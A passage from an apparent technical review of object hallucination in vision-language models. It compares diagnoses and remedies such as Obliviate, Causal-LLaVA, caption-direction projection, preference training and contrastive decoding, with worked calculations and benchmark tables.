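LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised 95% of the objects in the original photographs but correctly answered "no" for only 49% of the masked ones. Larger Qwen2-VL models did worse on masked objects. The 2-billion-parameter version rejected 94% of them, the 7-billion version 78% and the 72-billion version 64%.

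Some of these errors are reasonable guesses. A black rectangle with the shape and position of a laptop on someone's lap is evidence of a laptop, and a larger model may simply be better at inferring what the rectangle hides.

The paper's abstract claims that models hallucinate more on images they saw in training. The direct evidence comes from one model, LLaVA-1.5, which had a higher F1 on photographs from MSCOCO's validation set than on those from the training set, both masked and unmasked. Even if this holds for other models, it points to a different fault from co-occurrence bias. The two sets have similar object statistics, so a learned association between laptops and people at desks should cause as many errors on one as on the other. A gap in F1 suggests that the model has memorized particular photographs.

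The case for the output layer comes from the classifiers described in the first section, which detected that objects were absent more reliably than the model's own answers did. That experiment was small, covering one object, a dog, in one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The classifiers were trained on ordinary photographs, half of them with a dog, and tested on 177 photographs in which a mask covered the dog. The right answer was always "no", so a classifier that always output "no dog" would have scored 100%.

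The comparison also involves different vectors. The 95% figure comes from a classifier that averages the vectors at all the image positions, whereas the output layer receives only the last token's vector. If the image information doesn't reach the last token, the fault is in the language model's attention layers, not in the output layer. A classifier trained on the last token's vector alone would show whether the information gets there.

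The remedy, Obliviate, uses the model's own mistakes. The model captions images from its instruction data again, and the researchers look for objects that the reference captions don't support. They cut each faulty caption at commas, full stops and correctly named objects, and keep the piece that introduces the absent object, such as "and a dining table". Cutting this finely matters because the rest of the caption may be true. Training then minimises

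L = L_AR + α·L_DB,

where L_AR is the usual loss on correct answers and L_DB is the sum of log p(δ) over the hallucinated pieces δ, each given the image and the text before it. Lowering L_DB makes those pieces less likely. Only the output layer changes, which is about 2% of the parameters.

The weight α has to be small because L_DB has no lower limit. The gradient of log p with respect to a word's score is 1 − p, so the loss pushes the score down harder as the word becomes less likely. With α = 0.02, LLaVA-1.5-7B named an absent object in 38.0% of its captions, compared with 46.7% before treatment. With α = 0.05, the rate was 49.8%, and the model sometimes repeated itself.

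Li and colleagues applied Obliviate to seven models. They don't report how many of the objects present in the images the treated models recognised, but their other figures are enough to calculate it.

| Model | Masked objects rejected | Present objects recognised | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49% → 84% | 95% → 82% | 46.7% → 34.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51% → 77% | 94% → 84% | 44.7% → 33.0% |
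| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 66% → 80% | 93% → 86% | 17.7% → 16.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 66% → 70% | 94% → 92% | 19.7% → 19.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94% → 92% | 88% → 92% | 18.0% → 16.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 78% → 90% | 96% → 92% | 15.7% → 15.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64% → 90% | 95% → 85% | 15.4% → 15.2% |

Six of the seven models became better at rejecting masked objects but worse at recognising present ones. Accuracy still rose overall (from 72% to 83% for LLaVA-1.5-7B), but any general shift towards "no" would improve the accuracy of a model that starts out answering "yes" too often. The table can't show whether Obliviate weakened particular associations or just made the models less likely to answer "yes" in general.

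The caption results are also uneven. The rate fell by about a quarter for LLaVA-1.5 and by less than two points for the newer models. The newer models trained on 2,000 faulty captions instead of 12,000, but this probably doesn't explain their smaller drop, since Li and colleagues got LLaVA-1.5-7B down to 38.0% with 2,000. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image did fall for the 72-billion-parameter model, from 9.7% to 8.2%.

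The best evidence for treating only the output layer is a comparison on LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Unlearning that updated all the weights lowered the model's F1 on POPEv2 from 81.9% to 80.4%, and LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights throughout the model, lowered it to 77.6%. Obliviate, which changes only the output layer, raised it to 83.4%. This shows that the output layer is a safe place to make the change, but the bias may have originated elsewhere, because lowering the final score for "fork" can compensate for a fault anywhere earlier in the model.

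### Separating entangled objects

*Causal-LLaVA* locates the problem earlier in the model. It averages the model's vectors for each object category and plots the averages at successive stages. After the image encoder, the vector for a dining table clusters only a little with those of the ten objects that most often appear with it. After the connector, the eleven vectors lie close together and stay close through roughly the first 15 layers of the language model. They spread out around layer 30 and are close again at layer 40, the last.

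Instruction tuning trained this model's connector but not its encoder, which was frozen. That fits the paper's explanation that the instruction data created the clusters. But related objects also have related meanings and appear in the same photographs, and both could bring their average vectors closer together without causing hallucinations.

The remedy borrows the back-door adjustment from causal inference. Ordinary training learns

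P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) · P(z | X),

where X is an object in the image, Y the model's words and z the context of other objects. The adjustment replaces P(z | X) with P(z), so that each context counts according to how common it is overall:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) · P(z).

In the small matrix used earlier, forks appear in 80% of captions that mention a plate and in 35% of all captions. Suppose a model that detects a plate mentions a fork 90% of the time in contexts with forks and 20% of the time in others. The ordinary formula gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%, and the adjusted one gives 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.2 ≈ 45%. The model now mentions forks less often, but 35% is still the wrong frequency for a region where forks accompany 20% of plates.

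Summing over every context would be too slow in a large network, so *Causal-LLaVA* approximates the sum. It builds a dictionary with one average vector per object category, computed from 5,000 instances in the instruction data. A new module in the connector compares the image features with the dictionary, forms a weighted average of its entries and adds the result to the connector's normal output. A similar module in the last layer of the language model uses one dictionary for images and another for text.

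The formula's adjustment works only if P(z) does not depend on the image, but the approximation violates this condition because the module computes its weights by comparing the dictionary with the image. The paper presents this as an advantage because the estimate adapts to each input, but it also means the module could learn to add more of "fork" when it detects a plate. Training follows LLaVA's usual recipe, apart from a larger batch and a lower learning rate in one stage.

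The measured effect is small.

| Base model | POPE, random | POPE, adversarial | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7B | 71.7 → 72.7 | 67.2 → 67.5 | 33.0% → 30.9% |
| LLaVA, 13B | 78.6 → 79.5 | 70.1 → 70.8 | 30.3% → 28.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 87.3 → 88.2 | 84.2 → 84.6 | 52.1% → 51.4% |

All three models gained more on POPE's random questions than on its adversarial ones, so the gap between the two settings grew slightly. A method that weakens co-occurrence bias should help most on the adversarial questions, which ask about objects that often appear with those in the image. Recall rose a little in each case, so the captions did not improve by leaving objects out.

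These results count against entanglement as a main cause of hallucination. After the change, the plots show the dining table clearly separated from the objects that co-occur with it, through the last layer. If their closeness had caused most of the hallucinations, CHAIR_S should have dropped by much more than two points.

### Removing the directions that captions share

*When Language Overwrites Vision* attributes hallucination to the way training aligns images with text. The language model can only compare image vectors with word vectors if both lie in the same space, so training moves them closer together. The paper argues that training moves them too close, and that image vectors pick up statistical patterns of language that obscure visual detail.

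To find these patterns, the researchers take the vectors of words in training captions and compute their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. The leading directions were nearly identical for captions from several datasets. The correction removes the first k of them from each image vector v:

v′ = v − Σᵢ [(v − m) · kᵢ] kᵢ,

where m is the mean caption vector and kᵢ is the i-th direction. If v = (3, 4), m = (1, 0) and the only direction removed is (1, 0), then v′ = (1, 4). Every image patch ends up with the same value along that direction, so it can no longer carry information about the image. The correction needs no training. The paper also tries it during fine-tuning, with k = 2.

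The most relevant test, mentioned in the previous section, used photographs of dining tables without a person, cup or bottle. Removing the leading directions cut the rate at which the model reported the missing objects by over 50% on average. The paper found a smaller drop for captions in general, where CHAIR_S fell from 35.2% to 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 52.8% to 45.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The correction may therefore act on co-occurrence errors in particular, although the two rates measure different things. Running the same test on photographs without a table would show whether reports of cups and bottles also fall by half there.

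How the correction works is less clear. Two directions can't store which of thousands of objects go together, and the paper describes the leading ones as containing no information about the image. When the researchers translated individual patches into the nearest word, the untreated model often gave punctuation or words like "a" and "in", while the treated one gave "bench" and "refrigerator". The correction may strengthen the visual evidence without changing the prior. In the fork example, the odds would still start at 4:1, but the evidence against a fork would lower them by more than a factor of three.

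The paper supports its diagnosis with linear classifiers that detected objects more accurately after the leading directions were deleted. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a linear classifier can already ignore a direction by giving it no weight, so deleting the direction adds no information at that layer. The gain in accuracy may come from how the classifiers were trained, unless the deletion also changed what later layers computed.

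Qwen2.5-VL's recall stayed at about 67%, so its captions improved without naming fewer of the objects present. LLaVA-1.5's recall fell from 77.9% to 75.1%.

Fine-tuning the connector with the directions removed also helped outside everyday photographs. On satellite images, a language model rated how well Qwen2.5-VL's captions matched the reference captions, and the score rose from 63.9 to 74.7. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 72.3, which is most of the gain. According to the paper, its linear description of the bias may fail on images far from the training data, which is where a developer with a domain gap would need it.

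### Preference training

Preference training needs two answers to the same request about the same image, one faithful (y⁺) and one hallucinated (y⁻). The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a reference, and measures how much more or less likely each answer has become:

r(y) = β · log [ p_new(y) / p_reference(y) ]

Loss = −log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )

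Here β sets the scale and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both values of r are zero and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. With β = 0.1, if the faithful answer becomes twice as likely and the hallucinated one a tenth as likely, the scaled difference is 0.1 × log 20 ≈ 0.30 and the loss falls to 0.55. This loss pushes the model less as the difference grows, unlike the unlearning term in Obliviate.

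The loss depends only on the ratio between the two changes in likelihood. If the faithful answer becomes half as likely and the hallucinated one a fortieth as likely, the ratio is again 20 and the loss is the same. Training can therefore lower the loss while making both answers less likely.

Building the pairs takes much of the work. HII-DPO, by Yang and colleagues, is the clearest recent example of a method aimed at expected but absent objects. It uses the masked photographs described in the previous section, in which the model still tends to report a missing object such as a bathroom sink. An object detector masks what it finds and searches again until nothing is left. The model then describes each masked picture sentence by sentence, and the detector checks every object mentioned. When the same opening leads to a true sentence in one attempt and a sentence with an absent object in another,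 the two sentences become a pair.

Both sentences in a pair follow the same text, so training doesn't penalise the correct parts of a description that ends with an imaginary sink. Yang and colleagues took this idea from SENTINEL, the method in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025). The model writes both sentences itself, so it doesn't need a stronger model to supply them. The pairs came from 8,000 Visual Genome photographs, and the test used about 800 masked photographs from MSCOCO.

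The resulting fall in CHAIR_S, given in the previous section, was far larger than with any of the edits above. But the expected object is missing from every masked picture, so a model could also pass the masked test by learning to leave sinks out of its descriptions of bathrooms, without making more use of the picture. Measuring how often the model still names a sink that is present would help detect this.

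Other ways of building preference pairs may also reward captions that leave objects out. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) presents CHAIR-DPO, which scores the model's own answers with CHAIR_I, using a detector's output as the list of present objects. Suppose one caption mentions a knife, a bowl and an absent fork, and another mentions only the knife. The first scores 33% and the second 0%, so the second is preferable by this measure, although it leaves out the bowl.

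In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) examined four public preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that all of them name fewer kinds of object. To see how much of their improvement in CHAIR_I this explains, Lee made the original model end its captions earlier, until it covered the same share of the objects present as each trained version. The last column gives the part of the improvement that remained after this adjustment.

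| Model | CHAIR_I | Present objects named | Kinds of object per caption | Improvement left at equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 4.3 of 11.0 points |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 2.4 of 10.5 points |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 of 8.9 points |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | none measurable |

The captions ran to 75 to 93 words, compared with 90 for the original, so comparing lengths would have missed the change. On a second set of 500 photographs, RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR kept somewhat more of their improvement (5.0, 4.6 and 2.5 points). Fewer mentions alone therefore do not explain the improvement in RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO, and probably do not in CSR. HII-DPO was not among the four. Its improvement on masked photographs seems too large for fewer mentions alone to explain, but its CHAIR_S of 4.0% needs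 the same check.

*Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) criticises the field for improving the preference pairs while leaving the training objective unchanged, which does not guarantee that the model will use the image. One response is to vary the image too, training the model to prefer an answer paired with the right image over the same answer paired with a wrong one. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) compared five ways to make the wrong image, including noise, random crops and unrelated photographs, and settled on deleting or replacing the key objects. This keeps the scene that leads the model to expect those objects, whereas an unrelated photograph is too easy to reject.

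Khayatan and colleagues keep the picture fixed and weight each pair by how informative they estimate it to be. They target loaded questions, such as the one about the logo on an absent baseball cap, where the preferred answer is that there is no cap.

### Whether the diagnoses conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different properties. *Causal-LLaVA* measures how close the average vectors of two objects are, while Li and colleagues test whether a classifier can tell if an object is present. Both findings can hold for the same vectors. For example, (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but a classifier can separate them by the sign of the second number.

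The findings could also describe successive stages of one process. As the connector learns to turn image features into vectors that resemble words, it gives similar vectors to objects that appear in the same captions. The language model carries this similarity forward along with the visual evidence, and the output layer then gives "TV" a higher score because the picture contains a remote. On this account, each paper found the same association at the stage it studied.

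The studies disagree about where the bias originates. Li and colleagues attribute it mainly to the output layer, yet removing two directions from the image vectors reduced hallucination without changing that layer. *Causal-LLaVA* found little clustering in the encoder and focused on later stages, while Qu and Xie found that CLIP already recognises familiar pairs more easily. *When Language Overwrites Vision* traces the bias to text, whereas *Causal-LLaVA* traces it to the instruction data.

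A successful repair doesn't show where the fault lies, because an intervention at one point can offset a fault at another. A better experiment would apply the remedies to one model, separately and together, and record which errors each one removes. If Obliviate and the projection correct the same hallucinated forks, they are probably acting on a single association, but if their effects add up, there are at least two. This experiment is practical because all of these methods have already been run on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

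### Access, data and compute

The last column below gives the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mention an object that isn't in the photograph. The studies used different prompts and photographs, so only large differences between their results are informative.

| Remedy | Access | Data | Compute | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate | Weights of the output layer | 12,000 faulty captions with reference labels, 36,000 ordinary examples | 10 GPU-hours and 28 GB of memory for LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 46.7% → 34.7% |
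| *Causal-LLaVA* | The full training process | The original training data and 5,000 labelled instances | Retraining on 8 GPUs | 52.1% → 51.4% |
| Projection | Vectors that enter the language model | A sample of captions | No training | 52.8% → 45.6% |
| HII-DPO | Weights of the model | 8,000 photographs and an object detector | Ten descriptions per masked picture, then fine-tuning | 52.7% → 4.0% |

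Projection takes the least effort to try, and a developer can switch it off. Obliviate takes little more effort but requires reliable labels for the training images, and such labels are scarce outside MSCOCO. HII-DPO uses a detector instead of labels, so objects the detector misses lead to errors in training. In a new domain such as X-rays, a detector that misses a pacemaker would mark a true sentence about it as a hallucination, and training would teach the model not to mention pacemakers.

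*Causal-LLaVA* is hard to justify for an existing model because retraining is expensive and the gain is small. Only the developer of a closed model can apply any of these remedies to it, because they all require access to weights or internal vectors.

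## Correcting the output as it is generated

Developers who use a model through a vendor's service can't retrain it, and those who have the weights may lack the data or computing power. Depending on their access to the model, they can still change how the system picks its words or check the text afterwards.

| Correction | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Scores for the candidate words at every step, with the real image and with a degraded or missing one, and control over which word comes next |
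| Revising doubtful words | The finished text and the probability of each object word |
| Checking each named object | The finished text |

A service that returns only text therefore rules out contrastive decoding.

### Subtracting the scores for a noised image

At each step, a model scores every word in its vocabulary, and a word's probability is proportional to e^score. The system can then sample a word at random with these probabilities, or decode greedily by always taking the most likely word.

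Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, proposed running the model twice at each step, once with the image v and once with a copy v′ covered in random noise. Their method, VCD, combines the two scores for each word y:

score_VCD(y) = (1 + α) · score(y | v) − α · score(y | v′)

This equals score(y | v) + α · [score(y | v) − score(y | v′)], so a word gains if the clear image raises its score more than it raises the scores of other words. The noise is meant to hide the visual evidence and leave the prior. In one of the paper's examples, which shows a black banana, "black" became less likely as the noise increased, and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". Leng and colleagues also found that noise made models hallucinate more often both frequent objects and three objects that usually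 appear with a dining table.

Suppose a model wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether a photograph contains a fork. The correction with α = 1 works as follows.

| Answer | Score with the image | Score with the noised image | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.4 = 1.6 |
| no | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2 × 1.8 − 1.0 = 2.6 |

The probability of "yes" falls from 55% to 27%, and a greedy system now answers "no".

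The subtraction can also promote nonsense. If the word "zebra" scored −3 with the image and −12 with the noised one, its corrected score would be 2 × (−3) + 12 = 6, and it would beat both answers. VCD therefore considers only words that are reasonably likely given the real image:

p(y | v) ≥ β · max_w p(w | v), with β = 0.1.

Here "no" is 82% as likely as "yes" and remains eligible, while "zebra" is less than 1% as likely and drops out.

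The second run adds computation for every word. *ClearSight* (2025) lists two main drawbacks of VCD, which are much slower generation and less coherent text caused by subtracting the language prior.

### What happens to the prior

Contrastive decoding doesn't actually remove the prior. If a word's score is the sum of a prior b and visual evidence e, and the noised image leaves only b, then the corrected score is

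(1 + α)(b + e) − αb = b + (1 + α)e.

The prior keeps its full weight, and the evidence counts 1 + α times. In the fork example, the prior odds were 4:1 and the evidence 1:3. With α = 1, the corrected odds are 4:1 × 1:3 × 1:3 = 4:9, or a 31% chance of a fork, so the model outputs "no fork". This answer is usually right where forks are rare, but on the training scenes it is wrong 57% of the time, the same as when the prior was deleted.

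This calculation assumes that the plate is still recognisable under the noise. If the noise hides the plate too, the correction can make the hallucination worse. In the small matrix used earlier, 350 of the 1,000 captions mention a fork, so without a plate in view the odds of a fork are 7:13. Seeing the plate raises them to 4:1, and the evidence at the edge of the table lowers them to 4:3. The correction squares the odds with the image and divides by the odds without it:

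(4/3)² ÷ (7/13) ≈ 3.3, or a probability of 77%.

The chance of "fork" has risen from 57% to 77%, because the plate is visual evidence and now counts twice. To weaken a co-occurrence error, the second image would have to hide the evidence about the fork and keep the plate. Noise over the whole picture can't guarantee this. *Mask What Matters* (2026) instead removes the salient visual evidence from the second image, but in a photograph of a laid table, that evidence could well include the plate. The problem is smaller in captions, where the text may mention a plate before the model reaches the word "fork".

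### NoLan and the test of the image encoder

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) leave the image out of the second run in *NoLan* instead of adding noise to it. They based this on two experiments meant to test whether the image encoder or the language model causes object hallucinations.

To test the encoder, Ren and colleagues took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly in POPE's random setting on MSCOCO. They decided whether each object was present from the similarity between the encoder's vector for the picture and its vector for a phrase such as "A photo of a fork". This was right 83% of the time, and they conclude that the encoder detects objects well even when the full model fails.

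The figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. The published precision (84%) and recall (98%) imply that the object was present in about 82% of these cases, so most of the errors were denials of objects that were in the picture. A program that always output "present" would have scored 82%. When the object was absent, the encoder test was right only about 15% of the time. That result probably comes from fewer than a hundred questions, and it depends on the similarity threshold, but it gives no reason to rule out the encoder as a cause of the errors. The random setting is also POPE's easiest and hardly tests co-occurrence bias.

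The other experiment compared LLaVA-1.5's answer probabilities with and without the image. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, averaged 0.46 for wrong answers and 1.20 for right ones. Wrong answers were therefore closer to the model's text-only output, as expected if the language prior caused them. But without images, the model was right only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. If its text-only probabilities were mostly near an even split, any low-confidence answer would be close to them, and low-confidence answers are more often wrong whatever the cause.

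NoLan uses the same formula as VCD, with the text-only scores in place of those for the noised image. NoLan-Base sets α to 1. NoLan-Plus adapts it at each step, so that the correction is stronger when the two distributions are similar:

γ = ½ [D(p_image ‖ p_text) + D(p_text ‖ p_image)]

α = 0.8 × [tanh(1/γ) + 1]

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and tanh keeps α between 0.8 and 1.6. The adaptation seems slight in practice. At the average divergences for wrong answers, γ is 0.37 and α is 1.59, compared with 0.89 and 1.45 for right answers.

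On POPE's adversarial questions about MSCOCO images, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy was 79.0% with ordinary sampling, 80.9% with VCD, 83.2% with NoLan-Base, and 83.8% with NoLan-Plus. Ren and colleagues report gains from NoLan over ordinary sampling for all three models in their main POPE comparison.

The argument for the method defines hallucination as an answer that hardly depends on the image. This definition excludes cases where a model reports a fork because it detects a plate, since that answer depends on the image. The text-only run also lacks the plate that triggers the error, so subtracting its output can strengthen the error, as in the calculation above.

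### Shifting the balance between "yes" and "no"

The worked example assumed that noise makes "yes" more likely. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found the opposite for LLaVA-1.5-7B. On POPE's random MSCOCO questions, the model answered "yes" to 39% with the real images and 28% with the noised ones. Subtracting the noised-image scores, which lean towards "no", pushes the answers towards "yes", and with VCD the share rose to 46%. Half the objects asked about were present, so this brought the share closer to the correct 50%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about GQA images, the model already answered "yes" 54% of the time. VCD raised this to 63%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

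Leng and colleagues' own results show the same shift in two of three models. The table gives percentages for the adversarial MSCOCO questions before and after VCD. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | Present objects recognised | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.0 → 80.9 | 72.8 → 83.3 | 14.8 → 21.5 |
| Qwen-VL | 82.3 → 84.3 | 72.6 → 82.1 | 8.1 → 13.5 |
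| InstructBLIP | 75.8 → 79.6 | 79.0 → 79.4 | 27.3 → 20.3 |

A method meant to reduce hallucination made LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL report more absent objects in the setting where those objects are the most likely to appear alongside what is in the picture. Their accuracy still rose because they also recognised more of the objects that were present. Only InstructBLIP hallucinated less with this method.

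Yin and colleagues built two sham methods to show how little such gains mean. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On the random questions, these raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy to 87.6% and 89.6%, compared with 88.6% for VCD.

### Sampling and greedy decoding

Yin and colleagues also point out that VCD's limit on eligible words makes sampling behave like greedy decoding. In their example, a model asked about an absent cell phone gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling produces the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, a word needs at least a tenth of the top word's probability, here 9.12%, so "yes" is ineligible and the answer is always "no", even without VCD's subtraction step. On GQA images, the limit alone accounted for about half to nearly all of VCD's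 gain over sampling, depending on the model and setting.

Leng et al. and Ren et al. both used sampling as their baseline. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's MSCOCO questions alongside Yin et al.'s results with greedy decoding.

| Decoding | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, no correction | 83.3% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| Sampling with VCD | 87.7% | 85.4% | 80.9% |
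| Sampling with NoLan-Plus | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.8% |
| Greedy, no correction | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |
| Greedy with VCD | 88.6% | 86.2% | 81.9% |

The published figures imply that NoLan-Plus and plain greedy decoding both recognised about 76% of present objects and reported about 9% of absent ones on the adversarial questions. The studies may differ in other settings, but the close match suggests that NoLan's gain for this model comes mostly from making the answers less random.

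NoLan doesn't limit which words are eligible, but its formula has a similar effect. If the text-only scores for "yes" and "no" are about equal, subtracting them doesn't affect the comparison between the two answers, and the formula only multiplies the original scores by 1 + α. With α = 1, odds of 7:3 become 49:9, so the probability of the more likely answer rises from 70% to 84%. Ren and colleagues report that NoLan made the answers less uncertain, and they consider this an advantage.

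Yin and colleagues conclude that the gains from contrastive decoding have nothing to do with reducing hallucinations. Equal scores from sham methods can't establish that alone, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways. The results for captions are harder to dismiss, because captions have no balance of "yes" and "no" to shift. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured CHAIR_S for three models in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. SID in the table is a variant of VCD that keeps the whole image in the first run and only its least informative visual tokens in the second.

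| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with only the limit on eligible words | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

VCD uses the same limit but does worse than the limit alone for all three models, so the subtraction seems to undo part of the limit's benefit. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's correction for LLaVA-1.5 with random numbers of similar size, CHAIR_S was 51.4%, better than VCD's score.

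They also examined the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered "yes" to, out of 9,000 POPE questions on MSCOCO images. A useful correction would push the wrong answers towards "no" and leave the right ones alone. VCD pushed 96.5% of the wrong ones further towards "yes", by an average of 3.3 points of score, compared with 3.6 for the right ones. Adding the same constant to the score for every question gave an accuracy of 86.9%, better than greedy decoding (85.5%) and all three contrastive methods tested, although a constant contains no information about any image. The researchers chose the best constant on the same questions, which inflates its accuracy.

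The paper's summary that the correction is unrelated to hallucination fits VCD better than SID. SID also pushed both wrong and right answers towards "yes", but it pushed the wrong ones by 1.6 points and the right ones by 3.1. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, SID favoured the right one 69% of the time, compared with 52% for VCD. SID's correction therefore carries some information about whether the object is there, and changing the threshold for "yes" might make that information usable.

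Greedy decoding is the obvious first correction to try. It needs no second run, and it lowered CHAIR_S by more than a quarter for Qwen2.5-VL.

### Measuring the correction directly

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, accept much of this criticism but find that some contrastive methods help. Their benchmark avoids yes-or-no answers by asking which of five objects is in an MSCOCO photograph. In the main version, one option is right. The four wrong ones are the absent object most strongly associated with any object in the picture, one that suits the scene as a whole, one that doesn't, and one chosen at random.

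The measure compares how much the correction favours the right option g and a wrong option h:

CGM(g, h) = [score(g | v) − score(g | v′)] − [score(h | v) − score(h | v′)]

In the worked example, the correct answer was "no", and CGM is (1.8 − 1.0) − (2.0 − 2.4) = 1.2. With α = 1, the lead of "no" over "yes" rises by 1.2, from −0.2 to 1.0. If CGM is negative, a larger α reduces the correct answer's lead further.

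The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 questions. Without a correction, the model answered 71.1% correctly. ICD adds a misleading instruction to the prompt in the second run, and AvisC alters the visual tokens according to the attention they receive.

| Method | Accuracy, α = 1 | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 69.2% | 62 | 100 | 63.3% |
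| ICD | 77.5% | 135 | 8 | 83.2% |
| SID | 81.5% | 288 | 81 | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 83.1% | 255 | 15 | 87.2% |

VCD changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. SID corrected the most answers but also made many correct ones wrong, so its accuracy fell as α increased. ICD helped LLaVA-1.5-7B but made InstructBLIP less accurate, with the 7-billion-parameter version falling from 47.2% to 41.7%. AvisC improved all four models tested.

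This is the best evidence that contrastive decoding can work, but the accuracy figures appear to come from sampled answers, so part of the gain may again come from making the choice less random. The main results also average over all four kinds of wrong option, so they don't show whether AvisC helps with errors caused by objects that often appear together. All four models date from 2023, and AvisC needs access to the model's internals.

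### Why long responses go wrong

Zhou and colleagues found that hallucinations tend to come late in a description, as did Hsu and colleagues. One reason may be that the model comes to rely more on the text it has already written and less on the image. Ren and colleagues measured how much LLaVA-1.5's word probabilities differed with and without the image. The divergence averaged 1.36 for the first token of a response and 0.42 for the thirteenth, though it rose and fell in between. This doesn't prove that the model neglects the image, since many later words, such as "of" or "the", depend mainly on grammar.

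Chen and colleagues tested the influence of earlier text more directly. They had a model continue either a neutral opening or one that added adjectives and other details but no objects, and they matched the length of the continuations. CHAIR_S was 20.0% after the neutral opening and 31.7% after the descriptive one. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image barely changed (23.7% and 24.1%), so the descriptive opening probably led the model to mention more objects instead of making each mention less reliable.

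The result is also relevant to contrastive decoding, because all five methods that the CONCOR team tried made captions more descriptive. A method could stop the model from naming a fork that isn't in the image and still lead it to name more absent objects later in the caption.

### Revising a finished description

LURE, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a description after the model has written it. It is a separate vision-language model that takes the image and the faulty description and writes a better one. Its training examples are correct descriptions to which GPT-3.5 has added objects that would be likely in the scene. A placeholder meaning "I don't know" also replaces some object words, and LURE learns to restore the original description.

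In use, the procedure has four steps:

1. The original model describes the image.
2. For each object word, compute the uncertainty −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the word. If it exceeds a threshold, replace the word with the placeholder.
3. Do the same for any object mentioned beyond a certain point in the text.
4. The reviser rewrites the description, and either fills each placeholder with an object or removes it.

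With a threshold of 1, a fork with a probability of 20% has an uncertainty of 1.61 and is replaced with a placeholder, while a fork with a probability of 80% has an uncertainty of 0.22 and stays. Step 2 can therefore miss objects that come from the strongest associations, because the model gives them a high probability. Step 3 may still catch such a fork if it appears late in the text, and the training with added objects should teach the reviser to delete it even without a placeholder.

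Zhou and colleagues report that LURE reduced hallucination more than the best earlier method in six open models of the time, as measured by metrics such as CHAIR and by GPT and human ratings. LURE works with any model that gives the probabilities of its words. A service that returns only text doesn't give them, so step 2 is impossible and only a word's position can trigger a placeholder.

Unless the reviser makes good use of the image, it may fill the placeholder with the same object it was supposed to reconsider. For example, a language model tends to fill the blank in "A plate, a knife and a ___" with "fork" based on the text alone.

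### Checking each named object

The simplest check needs only the text and the picture. It lists the objects in the description, uses a second system to test whether each one is in the picture, and deletes those the system rejects. Woodpecker, a well-known example, has five stages, and Ren and colleagues object that many of them rely on other large models. This reliance makes the method computationally demanding, but it also lets developers apply it to a closed model.

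Asking a model to check its own output may achieve little. In Li and colleagues' comparison of answers and captions, a self-check would have deleted nothing from InstructBLIP's captions and almost nothing from MiniGPT-4's.

Using a different model as a checker helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Of the two LLaVA-NeXT models that Augustin and colleagues tested, one would have confirmed about half of the errors found in PaliGemma, and the other about a quarter. Taking a vote among several checkers, as Yu and colleagues did when they cleaned LLaVA's training data, doesn't help with a bias that most of them share.

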